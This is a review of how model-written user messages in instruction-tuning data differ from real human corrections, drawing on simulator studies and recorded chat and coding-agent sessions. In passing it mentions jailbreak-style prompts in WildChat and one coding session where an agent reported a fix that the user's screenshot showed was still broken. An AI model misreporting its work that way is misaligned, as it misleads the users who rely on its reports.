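# Synthetic User Messages and Real Human Corrections in Instruction Tuning

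## What a user turn does in instruction tuning, and what counts as a correction

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained language model, which can only continue a text, to answer requests as an assistant. The model first learns from finished conversations (supervised training). In most cases, it then writes its own replies and gets a score for them (reinforcement learning). People wrote some of the user messages in these conversations, and language models wrote many of the others because models are cheap and always available. A user message written by a model is called a synthetic user turn.

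People using an assistant often correct it in a few untidy words, sometimes while it is still working. An assistant trained on tidy, model-written user messages might misread these corrections. Whether it does depends partly on what user messages contribute to training.

### The transcript as training data

Take a short invented conversation. A user writes "open the budget file", the assistant opens the budget for 2025, the user writes "no, the other one", and the assistant opens the budget for 2026. To train on it, developers join the four messages into one string, with markers to show who is speaking, and cut the string into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then estimates the probability of each token from all the tokens before it. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

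$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for all other tokens. The model is therefore trained to predict the reply that follows a user message such as "no, the other one", but not the message itself. The user's words still affect the parameters because the model conditions on them when it predicts the reply.

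According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), prompts are masked because computing a loss on them wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), however, argues that a model with no learning signal from prompts may struggle to understand new ones, and proposes giving prompt tokens an adjustable weight instead of zero. With synthetic user turns, this could do harm as well as good, because the model would also learn to expect synthetic phrasing.

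The assistant turns included in the training loss vary, even between versions of the same model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a loss on every assistant turn for one version of Mellum 2. For the version that reasons before answering, the developers compute the loss only on the final turn of each training sample, and they split a long conversation into as many as five samples so that successive replies can each be the final turn.

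This choice matters especially for corrections, because a correction normally follows a mistake. In the budget example, a loss on every assistant turn rewards the model for opening the wrong file. *Repairs in a Block World* (Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi, 2024) measured the effect on two small models that take both images and text and had to pick out a block on a table. With the loss on all tokens, the two models chose the right block after a correction 26% and 44% of the time. With the loss on the final answer alone, they did so 47% and 54% of the time. Dropping only the mistaken answer from the loss, while keeping the user's words in it, gave 32% and 37%, so training on the mistake cannot explain the whole difference. The gain also did not carry over to the harder task of working out where the block should go. *AskToAct* (2025) marks the erroneous part of a dialogue and leaves only that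 part out of the loss.

### User turns in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the assistant has no finished reply to imitate, and a user simulator, a model that plays the user, usually writes the user's messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this setup. At turn $t$ the assistant has the conversation so far, $o_t = (u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)$, where the $u$'s are user messages and the $a$'s are replies. It writes $a_t$, and the user's reaction produces $o_{t+1}$. The user is thus the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what situation follows from an action. The simulator and the judge models that score the whole conversation at the end have a description of what the user wants. The assistant never sees this description and has to work out what the user wants.

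Here a user turn is still an input, as in supervised training, but it also determines which situations the assistant encounters. If the simulated user never writes "no, the other one", the assistant is never scored on understanding it. Suh and colleagues describe instruction-tuned models as nearly deterministic in this respect when they play the user, whereas people rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed.

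### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. In covariate shift, the best-studied kind, the inputs change but the rule for labelling them does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons of them.

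Let $z$ be what the user wants, $h$ the conversation so far and $m$ the new message. The right reply depends on $z$ and $h$ in the same way whether the message is synthetic or real. Someone who wants the 2026 budget should get the 2026 budget, however they ask. Synthetic and real messages differ in $p(m \mid z, h)$, the distribution of messages a user might write given what they want and the conversation so far. They also differ in timing. A person may write while an agent (an assistant that acts through tools, for instance by editing files) is halfway through a job, but a training set of completed turns has no user message at that point.

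The assistant cannot observe $z$. It has to infer it, and by Bayes' rule

$$p(z \mid m, h) \propto p(m \mid z, h)\, p(z \mid h)$$

so a model that has learned how synthetic users express themselves may draw the wrong conclusion from a person's words. The match with the textbook case is also not exact. Suppose a simulator writes "ok" only when satisfied, while people also write it when they have given up. Then the same visible message calls for different replies, and more has shifted than the wording.

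Before instruction tuning, however, the model has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including terse complaints. How much of that knowledge survives tuning, and whether the model can use it as an assistant, are empirical questions.

### Why errors compound

A misread message does more damage than one bad reply. The theory of imitation learning, which studies systems that learn by copying an expert, explains why. Suppose the learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps and never recovers from its first error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) puts the chance of a first error at step $t$ at $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. That error spoils step $t$ and every later step, $H-t+1$ in total, so for small $\epsilon$ the expected number of spoilt steps grows with the square of $H$. At an error rate of 5%, a ten-step task loses about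 2.4 steps on average and a twenty-step task about 7.8. If the learner recovered immediately after each error, the average losses would be 0.5 and 1.

A correction is a user's attempt to redirect an assistant that has made a mistake or misunderstood a request. An assistant that misreads corrections can't use them to recover from its errors.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) shows how one misreading persists. A user looking for a flight says "Not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite constraint, departure before six. This removes the flight the user wants from the set of candidates, so every later proposal will be wrong, however well the assistant handles the rest of the conversation. When the user rejects a proposal, the assistant can't tell from the rejection which earlier reading was at fault, and starting again would discard the correct readings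 too. Even a method built to find faulty readings ranked one as the most likely error in only 74.4% of failed conversations, in a controlled test at the highest error rate the paper tried.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulated chats, where models guessed early, relied on the guess and did not recover. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were passive and let wrong guesses stand. The objection is fair, so the result is only weak evidence of what happens when a user corrects a wrong guess.

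### Kinds of correction

A correction is a user message that says or implies that the assistant got the work wrong or misread the request. Researchers classify these messages differently. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, separates rejections and failure reports from corrections in a narrower sense (missing information or a change of approach), and calls all three "pushback". *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026), a study of agents that browse the web, sorts mid-task messages into additions, revisions and retractions. In the invented examples below, the user has asked an agent to build a sign-up page for a running club's race in May.

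| Kind | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | Refuses the work or wants it undone | "put the old page back" |
| Failure report | Says that the result does not work | "submit button still does nothing" |
| Revision | Changes a detail of the request that was wrong | "sorry its june not may" |
| Retraction | Withdraws part of the request | "forget the tshirt sizes" |
| Added requirement | Asks for something further | "has to work on phones too" |
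| Interruption | Stops or redirects the agent before it has finished | "stop, wrong folder" |

The kinds overlap, because interruption is a matter of timing and an interrupting message can also be any of the other kinds. It can even repeat an earlier message word for word, in which case only its timing marks it as a correction. In one session that Baumann and colleagues reproduce, the user asked for an edit to a README file, the agent started running installation commands, and the user stopped it and sent the original request again verbatim.

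A revision doesn't always mean the agent was at fault, since the mistake may be the user's own. An added requirement is a correction only if it implies that the work so far falls short, and definitions differ on this point. The labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, exclude information the agent could not have had and requests for the next step after finished work, but include questions in which the user doubts one of the agent's choices. "Has to work on phones too" might count as pushback under the scheme of Baumann and colleagues but not under that of *SWE-WhatIf*, so rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

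### Repair, and "no, the other one"

In conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, "repair" means the ways people deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The form that most resembles correcting an assistant is third-position repair, which Albert and de Ruiter (2018) describe in *Repair*. One person speaks, the other's response reveals a misunderstanding, and the first speaker corrects it in the third turn, as in "No, I mean Al".

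The budget example follows this pattern, and its third turn can't be understood on its own. "No" rejects what the assistant just did. "One" stands for "file", a noun from the request. "Other" means the file in a pair that the assistant did not pick, so its meaning depends on which files exist and which one the assistant opened. If the assistant had opened the 2026 budget first, the same four words would have meant the 2025 one. If there were three budget files, the message would be ambiguous, and the assistant should ask which one the user meant.

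This is why the wrong turn has to stay in the context even if developers exclude it from the loss. Chiyah-Garcia and colleagues point out that corrections such as "The right one!" make sense only together with the instruction and the robot's mistaken guess. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) gives the example of a user who says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40". A system that treats the second message as a new order sends Robert 90 euros in total.

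### How a clean test hides the failure

Suppose an assistant gets 5% of clean requests wrong and 30% of terse corrections (both rates are invented). If a share $q$ of the test messages are terse corrections, its overall error rate is

$$E = (1-q) \times 5\% + q \times 30\%$$

The result is 5.5% when $q$ is 2%, barely worse than on clean requests alone, and 16.5% when $q$ is 46%. Baumann and colleagues found pushback at roughly the 46% rate in real coding sessions, but not all of it was terse, so the 16.5% is an illustration rather than an estimate.

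The mix also determines whether developers notice an improvement. If better training halved the error on terse corrections, the overall error would fall from 5.5% to 5.2% on the first test, a change that noise could easily hide, and from 16.5% to 9.6% on the second.

### Three claims

The worry about synthetic user turns contains three claims, and they need different evidence.

To show that synthetic and human messages differ, researchers have to compare messages with the same purpose at similar points in a conversation. Otherwise, a difference in style may only reflect a difference in tasks.

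Testing whether models do worse with messages from real people than with synthetic ones requires keeping the assistant and the tasks the same and changing only the user's messages. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) came close. The older model GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of coding and maths problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4% when the user was a model trained on real people's messages. That simulator is still a stand-in for people. A drop like this might also arise because the messages carry less information, in which case any reader would do worse. Comparing models with human readers helps to separate the two explanations. In one task, people and models read the same dialogues and had to pick a block. After a correction, people picked the right block 75% of the time and the models 43% to 60%, so the corrections held information that the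 models failed to use.

The third claim is that training on synthetic turns causes the deficit. This could be false even if the first two claims are true. Whoever wrote the user turns, models might struggle with terse corrections because these require close tracking of context, or because the training loss included the assistant's mistakes that came before them. A test would train two assistants from the same starting model, with the same tasks and scoring, changing only the source of the user turns, and then try both on corrections written by people. Suh and colleagues ran the training half of that design with different simulators. They measured which assistant people preferred and performance on general tasks, but did not test corrections separately.

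## How model-written user messages enter training data

Synthetic user turns enter training in two ways. In the earlier method, developers generate conversations in advance and store them for supervised training. In the later one, a simulator writes the user's turns live while the assistant is trained with reinforcement learning.

### Generated instructions

Human-written instructions are expensive, and people tend to write ones for the same popular tasks. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had the pretrained model GPT-3 write most of them. They began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step they put eight instructions into a prompt, six from the human-written set and two from the model's earlier output, and GPT-3 added new ones. It then wrote an example input and output for each. For classification tasks it wrote the label first, because otherwise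 the inputs tended to fit one label (a task about spotting grammar errors got mostly grammatical sentences). This produced 52,445 instructions, about 16 words long on average. In a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 54% came with an example that was right in every part.

*Self-Instruct* added a new instruction to its pool only if the instruction's ROUGE-L similarity to every existing one was below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *Self-Instruct* also removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, or that were too long or too short. These filters make sense for standalone tasks but would work badly on corrections. "No, the other one" and "no, the first one" share three of their four words in order and score 0.75, so the filter would remove the second as a duplicate. This problem did not arise in *Self-Instruct*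 because each example had one user turn, with no earlier reply to correct.

### A model on both sides of the conversation

Chat models also need follow-up messages. In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) got them by having ChatGPT write both sides of a conversation in one go. They prompted it with a question from Quora or Stack Overflow and a template describing a chat between a human and an AI assistant. The 111,500 conversations cost about $100 in fees. In the template, the human's only task is to "ask related questions on related topics or previous conversation" until there are no more questions, with no instructions for a dissatisfied user.

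In one published example, which the authors say they did not cherry-pick, a user has trouble with a Google Play account. The assistant suggests clearing the app's cache, and the user asks, "What if clearing the cache and data doesn't work?" A person with this problem would probably have tried the fix and reported whether it worked. The simulated user has no phone to try it on, so it asks a hypothetical question instead.

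ChatGPT's replies were short when it wrote the whole conversation at once. For the next version, Xu and colleagues replaced them with new replies that a second ChatGPT wrote one at a time. Each user message still responded to the old reply. This matters little for a general question, but a correction would refer to a mistake that is no longer there.

*Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes UltraChat, a dataset of about 1.5 million conversations in which separate copies of ChatGPT played the user and the assistant. It contains no human queries. Much of the design was meant to vary the opening lines. ChatGPT named 30 broad topics, split each into 30 to 50 subtopics, and wrote ten questions for each subtopic, then ten more from each question. Other openings came from Wikidata entries, 20 kinds of writing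 task, and web texts with a generated instruction attached.

The model copy playing the user received the conversation so far and a prompt telling it to adopt a personality. When given only the conversation, it tended to slip into the assistant's role. The developers later deleted lines such as "Thank you" because they were too polite to be realistic, so this filter removed artifacts of the simulation rather than the messiness of human writing.

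### Trained and sampled users

In *PlatoLM*, Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023) objected early on to having ChatGPT role-play users, arguing that it had learned to be the assistant and so could not fully learn how people ask questions. They trained a user simulator, Socratic, on 20,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT, computing the loss on the users' messages instead of the replies. Socratic then questioned ChatGPT until the conversation reached 2,048 tokens, and the researchers trained the assistant, PlatoLM, on these transcripts.

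Socratic is a predecessor of today's fine-tuned simulators, but it was trained on conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. Xu and colleagues point out in *Baize* that people tend to share conversations they are satisfied with, so the training data probably contains a smaller proportion of complaints than ChatGPT conversations overall.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used no topics or seed questions. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued the text by writing a user message. They then gave it that message to get a reply, and collected 4 million instructions this way.

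This works even on models whose developers masked user messages out of the loss. The paper suggests that such models may still memorise something about how instructions are distributed, but leaves the question open. If so, oddities in the user messages used to train one model can carry over into those it writes for the next.

To generate follow-up messages, the researchers added another opening marker after the reply. The smaller model sometimes stopped writing as the user, so they added a system prompt that restated the role. Developers can then filter the output by several measures, including distance from the nearest similar instruction and a quality rating from "very poor" to "excellent" that another Llama model assigns. A short correction such as "no, the other one" would probably get a low quality rating.

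### Role-playing users in reinforcement learning

Stored conversations are fixed, whereas a simulator in reinforcement learning reacts to what the assistant has just written. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used this to score replies by what they lead to. The usual reward judges one reply at a time, which favours answering at once over asking what the user meant. Theirs is an average over possible futures:

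$$\mathrm{MR}(a_t \mid o_t, z) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R(o_t, a_t, f \mid z)\big]$$

Here $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ the assistant's reply, $z$ the user's goal and $f$ a continuation of the conversation. $R$ is a score for the finished task plus a judge model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length. The average is estimated from a few sampled continuations of limited length, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In the writing task, for example, the simulator's goal is based on a summary of a published article, and the task score measures how closely the final document matches that article.

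A reply's reward depends on what the simulated user writes next. If the simulated user accepts a reply that a person would have rejected, the reply can still score well. Wu and colleagues also use the rewards to pick the best reply at each turn and keep the resulting conversations for supervised training, so the simulated user's messages enter stored datasets too.

The simulator is usually an instruction-tuned model with a prompt. Suh and colleagues call this the most widely adopted approach, since it is simple and needs no human data. Their prompt tells the model that it is "role-playing as a human USER", asks it not to go into too much detail, and gives it a goal for the conversation. Another model writes the goal by summarising a real conversation, so the goal describes what the person wanted, such as "rewriting a text concisely", but leaves out the words they used. Two variants add some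 realism, though a model still writes every follow-up message in both. One takes the first message from a real user, and the other adds a random persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers.

Later work extended the setup to agents. *MUA-RL* (2025) mixes simulated user messages with real tool calls during training. *UserRL* (2025) provides training environments with Qwen3-32B or GPT-4o as the user, and reports that its agents could do even better with real users, who offered helpful guidance. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compares prompted and trained simulators, and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the users' intents.

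*Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of October 2026, developers were training and testing tool-using agents "almost exclusively" with simulated users who state every detail clearly. To create a harder user, the researchers blank out random sentences from the same simulator before the agent sees them. This makes the messages incomplete, but the remaining sentences are as well written as before.

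### Agent trajectories without a user

Coding agents also learn from trajectories, which record an agent's tool calls from the start of a task to the end. Baumann and colleagues compare SWE-chat with ten earlier agent datasets, of which eight contain trajectories and none contains human prompts. A person may still have written some of the tasks, since a task can come from a GitHub bug report, but that person isn't there to correct the agent when it edits the wrong file.

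*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models with openly published training data, describes tool-use data from both real and simulated tools. About 29,000 trajectories use real services such as web search, all with a single user turn. Another 200,000 come from SimFC, a dataset in which OpenAI models wrote everything, including the user's requests and the tools' responses. Of these, 42.3% have more than one user turn. So in this tool-use data, a model wrote every user message after the first.

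### The share of synthetic prompts in an open recipe

The same report lists the sources of the 2,152,112 prompts for the supervised training of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without reasoning first. It does not sort them by who wrote them, but the list allows a rough count:

| Source of prompts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People writing to or for a chatbot (WildChat, OpenAssistant) | 309,538 | 14.4% |
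| Clearly model-written (persona-based maths and Python, Evol CodeAlpaca, SimFC) | about 562,000 | 26.1% |
| Logic puzzles and verifiable reasoning problems | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| Everything else | about 810,000 | 37.6% |

WildChat collects people's real conversations with ChatGPT models, and volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. "Everything else" includes older benchmarks turned into instructions by templates, and existing prompts with machine-checkable constraints added. The model-written share is therefore between 26% and 86%, depending mostly on how the hybrids are counted. The human share is easier to determine. WildChat and OpenAssistant together supply only 4% of the prompts for the 7-billion-parameter version that reasons before answering.

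These figures count prompts rather than user turns, but follow-up messages matter more for corrections. The developers added 10,000 multi-turn conversations to Olmo 3's next training stage, which teaches the model to prefer the better of two replies. In half of the conversations, a model extended a single prompt with follow-up requests. In the other half, the earlier user turns are related but independent questions, or paraphrases of the prompt. The second method can't produce corrections because no user turn responds to the reply before it.

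Olmo 3 is only one recipe, and others may differ a lot. Counting the model-written user messages in a recipe requires a published list of its sources, which is often missing even for models anyone can download. Xu and colleagues noted in *Magpie* that the alignment data for models such as Llama-3-Instruct stayed private although the weights were open.

### Why realistic corrections are rare

Style is the best-measured difference between model-written and real user messages. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations between people and assistants and compared them with conversations in which GPT-4o played the user. Given a plain prompt, GPT-4o often wrote messages that were too wordy and too polite.

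The authors infer that the model's training as an assistant causes this. The inference is plausible and fits with the UltraChat and Magpie simulators slipping out of the user's role. But it can't be the full explanation, because detailed user profiles made the messages more realistic without any retraining.

A second reason, inferred from how the pipelines work, is that a bad reply has little effect on the simulated user. The users in Baize, UltraChat and Magpie have no private goal that the assistant could misread. In Baize, the same model writes both sides of the conversation, so it will probably miss its own factual errors when it writes as the user. Simulators in reinforcement learning do have a goal and can object when a reply doesn't meet it. But they usually judge a reply by reading it, whereas a person can press the submit button and find that it still does nothing. One could test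 this by letting a simulator run the assistant's code and checking whether it reports more failures.

Interruptions are missing by design, because in the usual setup the simulator writes only after the assistant has finished.

Developers also clean their data. Olmo 3 used GPT-4.1 to rewrite one set of chat prompts for clarity before reinforcement learning, removed "excessive basic greetings" from WildChat, and capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts for preference training. These steps are documented, but it is an inference that they remove corrections, since a noise filter may or may not catch a message like "stop, wrong folder".

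Selecting good replies may matter more than filtering user messages. When Wu and colleagues keep the best reply at each turn, the stored conversation contains fewer mistakes for a user to correct. Replacing replies in real conversations can cause a related problem. For supervised training, the Olmo 3 team replaced WildChat's original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies with replies by GPT-4.1. If a user had corrected a mistake in the original reply, that correction now follows a reply that may not contain the mistake.

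## How people correct chatbots and coding agents in recorded sessions

Two public collections of chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, supply most of the evidence on how people correct chatbots. For coding agents, the main sources are SWE-chat and Anthropic's study of its own product. How each source collected its data affects which corrections appear in it.

### Two collections of chat logs

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let the researchers record and publish their conversations.

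*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) also draws on conversations from a free website that required no registration. Visitors could talk to a single model or compare the answers of two. The site offered 25 models, but the default was Vicuna, an early open model, and almost half of the conversations are with its 13-billion-parameter version.

| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
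| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users (estimated from internet addresses) | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Models | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 25 models, mostly open ones |
| User messages per conversation | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Tokens per user message | 296 | 70 |
| Messages and replies in English | 53% | 78% |
| Most common use | Help with writing | Coding |

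People came to the two sites for different reasons. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. A complaint in such a session may be part of the test. Someone might tell a model that a correct answer is wrong to see whether it gives in. Scripts probably submitted some of the messages, since Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical ones.

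WildChat is closer to everyday use, but a free, anonymous service attracts an unrepresentative group of users. At least one of two automatic filters flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of these were sexual. Thousands of messages contain prompts copied from the internet that are meant to get around the model's rules. Users who knew their conversations would become public probably also left out confidential work.

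The models in both collections are old. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna made many mistakes that current models don't make, so the mix of complaints has probably changed. The way people phrase them may have changed less.

### How often follow-up messages carry feedback

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for messages in which users react to a model's last reply without anyone asking them to. One of the authors read the first 300 LMSYS conversations with more than one user message and dropped those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 (35%) contained feedback, 101 pieces in all:

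| Category | What the user does | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | Asks for the same thing again, often in other words | 37 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the reply should have contained | 24 |
| Make aware with correction | Says that the reply is wrong and how to fix it | 18 |
| Make aware without correction | Says only that the reply is wrong | 13 |
| Positive feedback | Thanks or praises the model | 9 |

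Negative feedback outnumbers praise by ten to one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues find this unsurprising, since users can get a better answer by correcting the model but not by thanking it.

The user tells the model outright that it was wrong in only 31 of the 101 cases. Users most often respond to a bad answer by asking again, and a repeated request looks like a new one unless the reader compares it with the earlier message. A request for clarification can also be hard to distinguish from a new question. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general description, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" An automatic labeller marked this as a sign that the description had left something out, but the human annotator marked it as a new question.

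Not all corrections are terse. The pieces of feedback that a model later extracted from the whole dataset averaged 52.5 tokens, or roughly 40 words. That average includes rephrased requests, which repeat most of the original, and a few very long messages can raise it.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat. They report that feedback makes up more than half of users' messages later in long conversations. The exact share is unclear because the paper's figures are inconsistent. One table shows feedback in 271 of 327 follow-up messages, while the averages in another imply that most follow-ups had none. The sample also over-represents feedback, because the LMSYS conversations were all ones where Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found it. People who got what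 they wanted have usually left by the fifth message, so those still writing are more likely to have a complaint.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether refusals or vague requests explained the complaints. Refusals made up under 3% of replies and were no more common before negative feedback than elsewhere. Vague requests may explain some of the complaints in LMSYS, where the prompts that drew negative feedback were less specific than average, but WildChat showed no such difference. Most complaints therefore seem to be about the content of the answer.

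### How reliably people and models can label feedback

Human annotators agree fairly well on what counts as feedback. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. When a second annotator relabelled part of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' sample, kappa was 0.65 for whether a message contained feedback. When both annotators saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues got a kappa of 0.70 for telling feedback from no feedback, and 0.60 for choosing among all six labels (the five categories plus "no feedback").

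Automatic labelling was much worse. In the test conversations of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, the open model Mixtral marked 134 passages as feedback, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 actual feedback passages. Using an improved prompt from Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback in their fully labelled conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

Large counts based on such labels need caution. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran Mixtral over 334,319 LMSYS conversations and extracted 173,859 pieces of feedback, but in the test more than half of its extractions were wrong. Mixtral also found feedback in 454 of 1,000 LMSYS conversations and 485 of 1,000 WildChat conversations. They conclude that the two datasets are similar, but these counts show only that Mixtral flags about as many conversations in each.

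Text labels are also limited because dissatisfied people don't always show it. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested whether classifiers could identify user messages that came right after an unsatisfactory reply, using conversations in which ChatGPT users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply. On a score where guessing gives 17.8%, the best methods reached about 33%, and GPT-5.1 reached 26% when it read only the user's message. The dataset is small and a careful human reader might do better, but counts made from text probably miss a good deal of dissatisfaction.

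Some messages are very short. One user typed "INSTAGRAM BIO FOR A APPLE WATCH SHOP'S INSTGRAM", got a bio, and replied "SHORTER". Context helped some classifiers. When Saito and colleagues added the user's previous message to the input, one method's score rose from 20% to 33%.

Others mix approval with a complaint. A user in Liu and colleagues' sample wrote, "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", after a reply that had evidently stopped too early. A model that used only the first two words as feedback would treat the task as complete.

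### Pushback in coding sessions

Sessions with coding agents run much longer than chats. Entire, an open-source tool, saves transcripts of developers' agent sessions alongside their code. When a developer turns it on in a public repository, the transcripts are public too, and Baumann and colleagues automatically download them for their dataset, SWE-chat. By September 2026, SWE-chat held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, over three times as many sessions as the first release in April. They contain more than 229,000 user prompts, about 13 per session, and 2 million tool calls. About 69% of the sessions are with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

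In the Claude Code sessions, users push back in 45.7% of prompts and interrupt the agent in another 4.5%. These rates stayed fairly stable between January and September 2026 and are about the same whether the agent wrote all of the code or none of it.

In one published session, a user points out that the agent overlooked an available API field. Another user undoes work the agent has already committed and asks for a completely different approach. In a third session, the agent reports that it has fixed a feature, and the user replies with a screenshot showing that it is still broken. SWE-chat leaves out images that users attach, so training data from such an exchange includes the complaint but not the image that supports it.

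Claude Code has a mode in which it writes a plan and presents it before changing any code. Presenting the plan makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it is the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Many users evidently read the plan and stop the agent before it can act on it.

Pushback varied by task and was highest, at 74%, for prompts about user interfaces and for prompts about debugging version-control metadata. The debugging prompts came mostly from Entire's own repository, so their rate may reflect only one team's project. The rate for user interfaces may be high because a person can see at a glance that a page looks wrong, while an agent working from the code often can't.

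Pushback also includes changing the requirements mid-task, even if the agent did exactly as it was told. The labelling instructions exclude routine next steps, such as "change the button color to blue". But that message could be a next step or a complaint, depending on what colour the user had in mind before, which the transcript may not show. Analyses of failed sessions address why agents provoke so much pushback.

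### How far to trust the 46%

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, assigned the pushback labels for the full dataset. To test it, two of the researchers independently labelled 90 prompts, agreeing on whether a prompt was pushback 94% of the time. They then settled their disagreements and added ten earlier examples, which gave them 100 reference labels. Qwen3.5-9B matched 79% of these. GPT-5.4 matched 83% but cost too much, because the labeller has to read the whole session up to each prompt.

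Because 21% of the labels are wrong, the true rate could be well above or below 46%. It is about 43% if the model mislabels pushback and ordinary prompts at the same rate, but could be as low as 25% or as high as 67% if all the mistakes went in one direction. The division into corrections, rejections and failure reports is less reliable, as the model got only 67% of those labels right. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

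The sample comes from 589 people who chose to install a new tool and work in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the tool. Agents may behave differently on a company's private code. Bad sessions are also likely to be missing, because if a developer gives up and throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit and the transcript never reaches the dataset. The real rate of pushback could therefore be higher.

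Other sources suggest that frequent correction is normal outside this group. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watch an agent's output and step in when needed. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarises a study of 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task at the start and refined their requests as they went. Neither finding is a rate per prompt, so they are better evidence that correction is common than that the rate is 46%.

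### Three types of user

Baumann and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to sort whole sessions into four groups by how the user behaved. An expert nitpicker knows the subject, keeps the same goal throughout and sends precise corrections about how to carry it out. A vague requester gives broad instructions, leaves most decisions to the agent and rarely corrects it in detail. A mind changer revises the goal. In one such session, the user first wanted to hide a command and then decided to remove it. The fourth group holds sessions that fit none of these or are too short to judge.

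Expert nitpickers are the most common type, even in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code. They account for 36.7% of those sessions. Mind changers account for 4.6% of vibe coding sessions and 8.0% of other sessions.

An agent should interpret corrections from nitpickers and mind changers differently, but users seldom say which kind they are making. With a nitpicker, the original goal still stands, so the agent should change only what the user mentioned. When a mind changer objects, some of the earlier instructions no longer apply, and an agent that tries to satisfy both the old and the new ones will get it wrong.

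The types are less useful, however, as a guide to terse corrections. Under the labelling instructions, the model should choose "vague requester" if the user mostly sends short commands, confirmations or choices between options. A developer who writes "wrong folder" may therefore get this label despite knowing exactly which folder is right. The labels are also rough. The two human annotators agreed on 79% of sessions, and GPT-5.4 matched the reference labels on 69%. A user's type can also change between sessions, and their most common type matches individual sessions only about three quarters of the time.

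### How often the agent asks first

An agent that asks before acting can spare the user a correction. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupt it. But in the 500,000 Claude Code sessions covered by Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent asked more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

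The interruption rates are not far apart. Anthropic reports that new users interrupt in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, compared with 4.5% in SWE-chat. The two studies differ more in how often the agent stops, and the most likely explanation is that they count different things.

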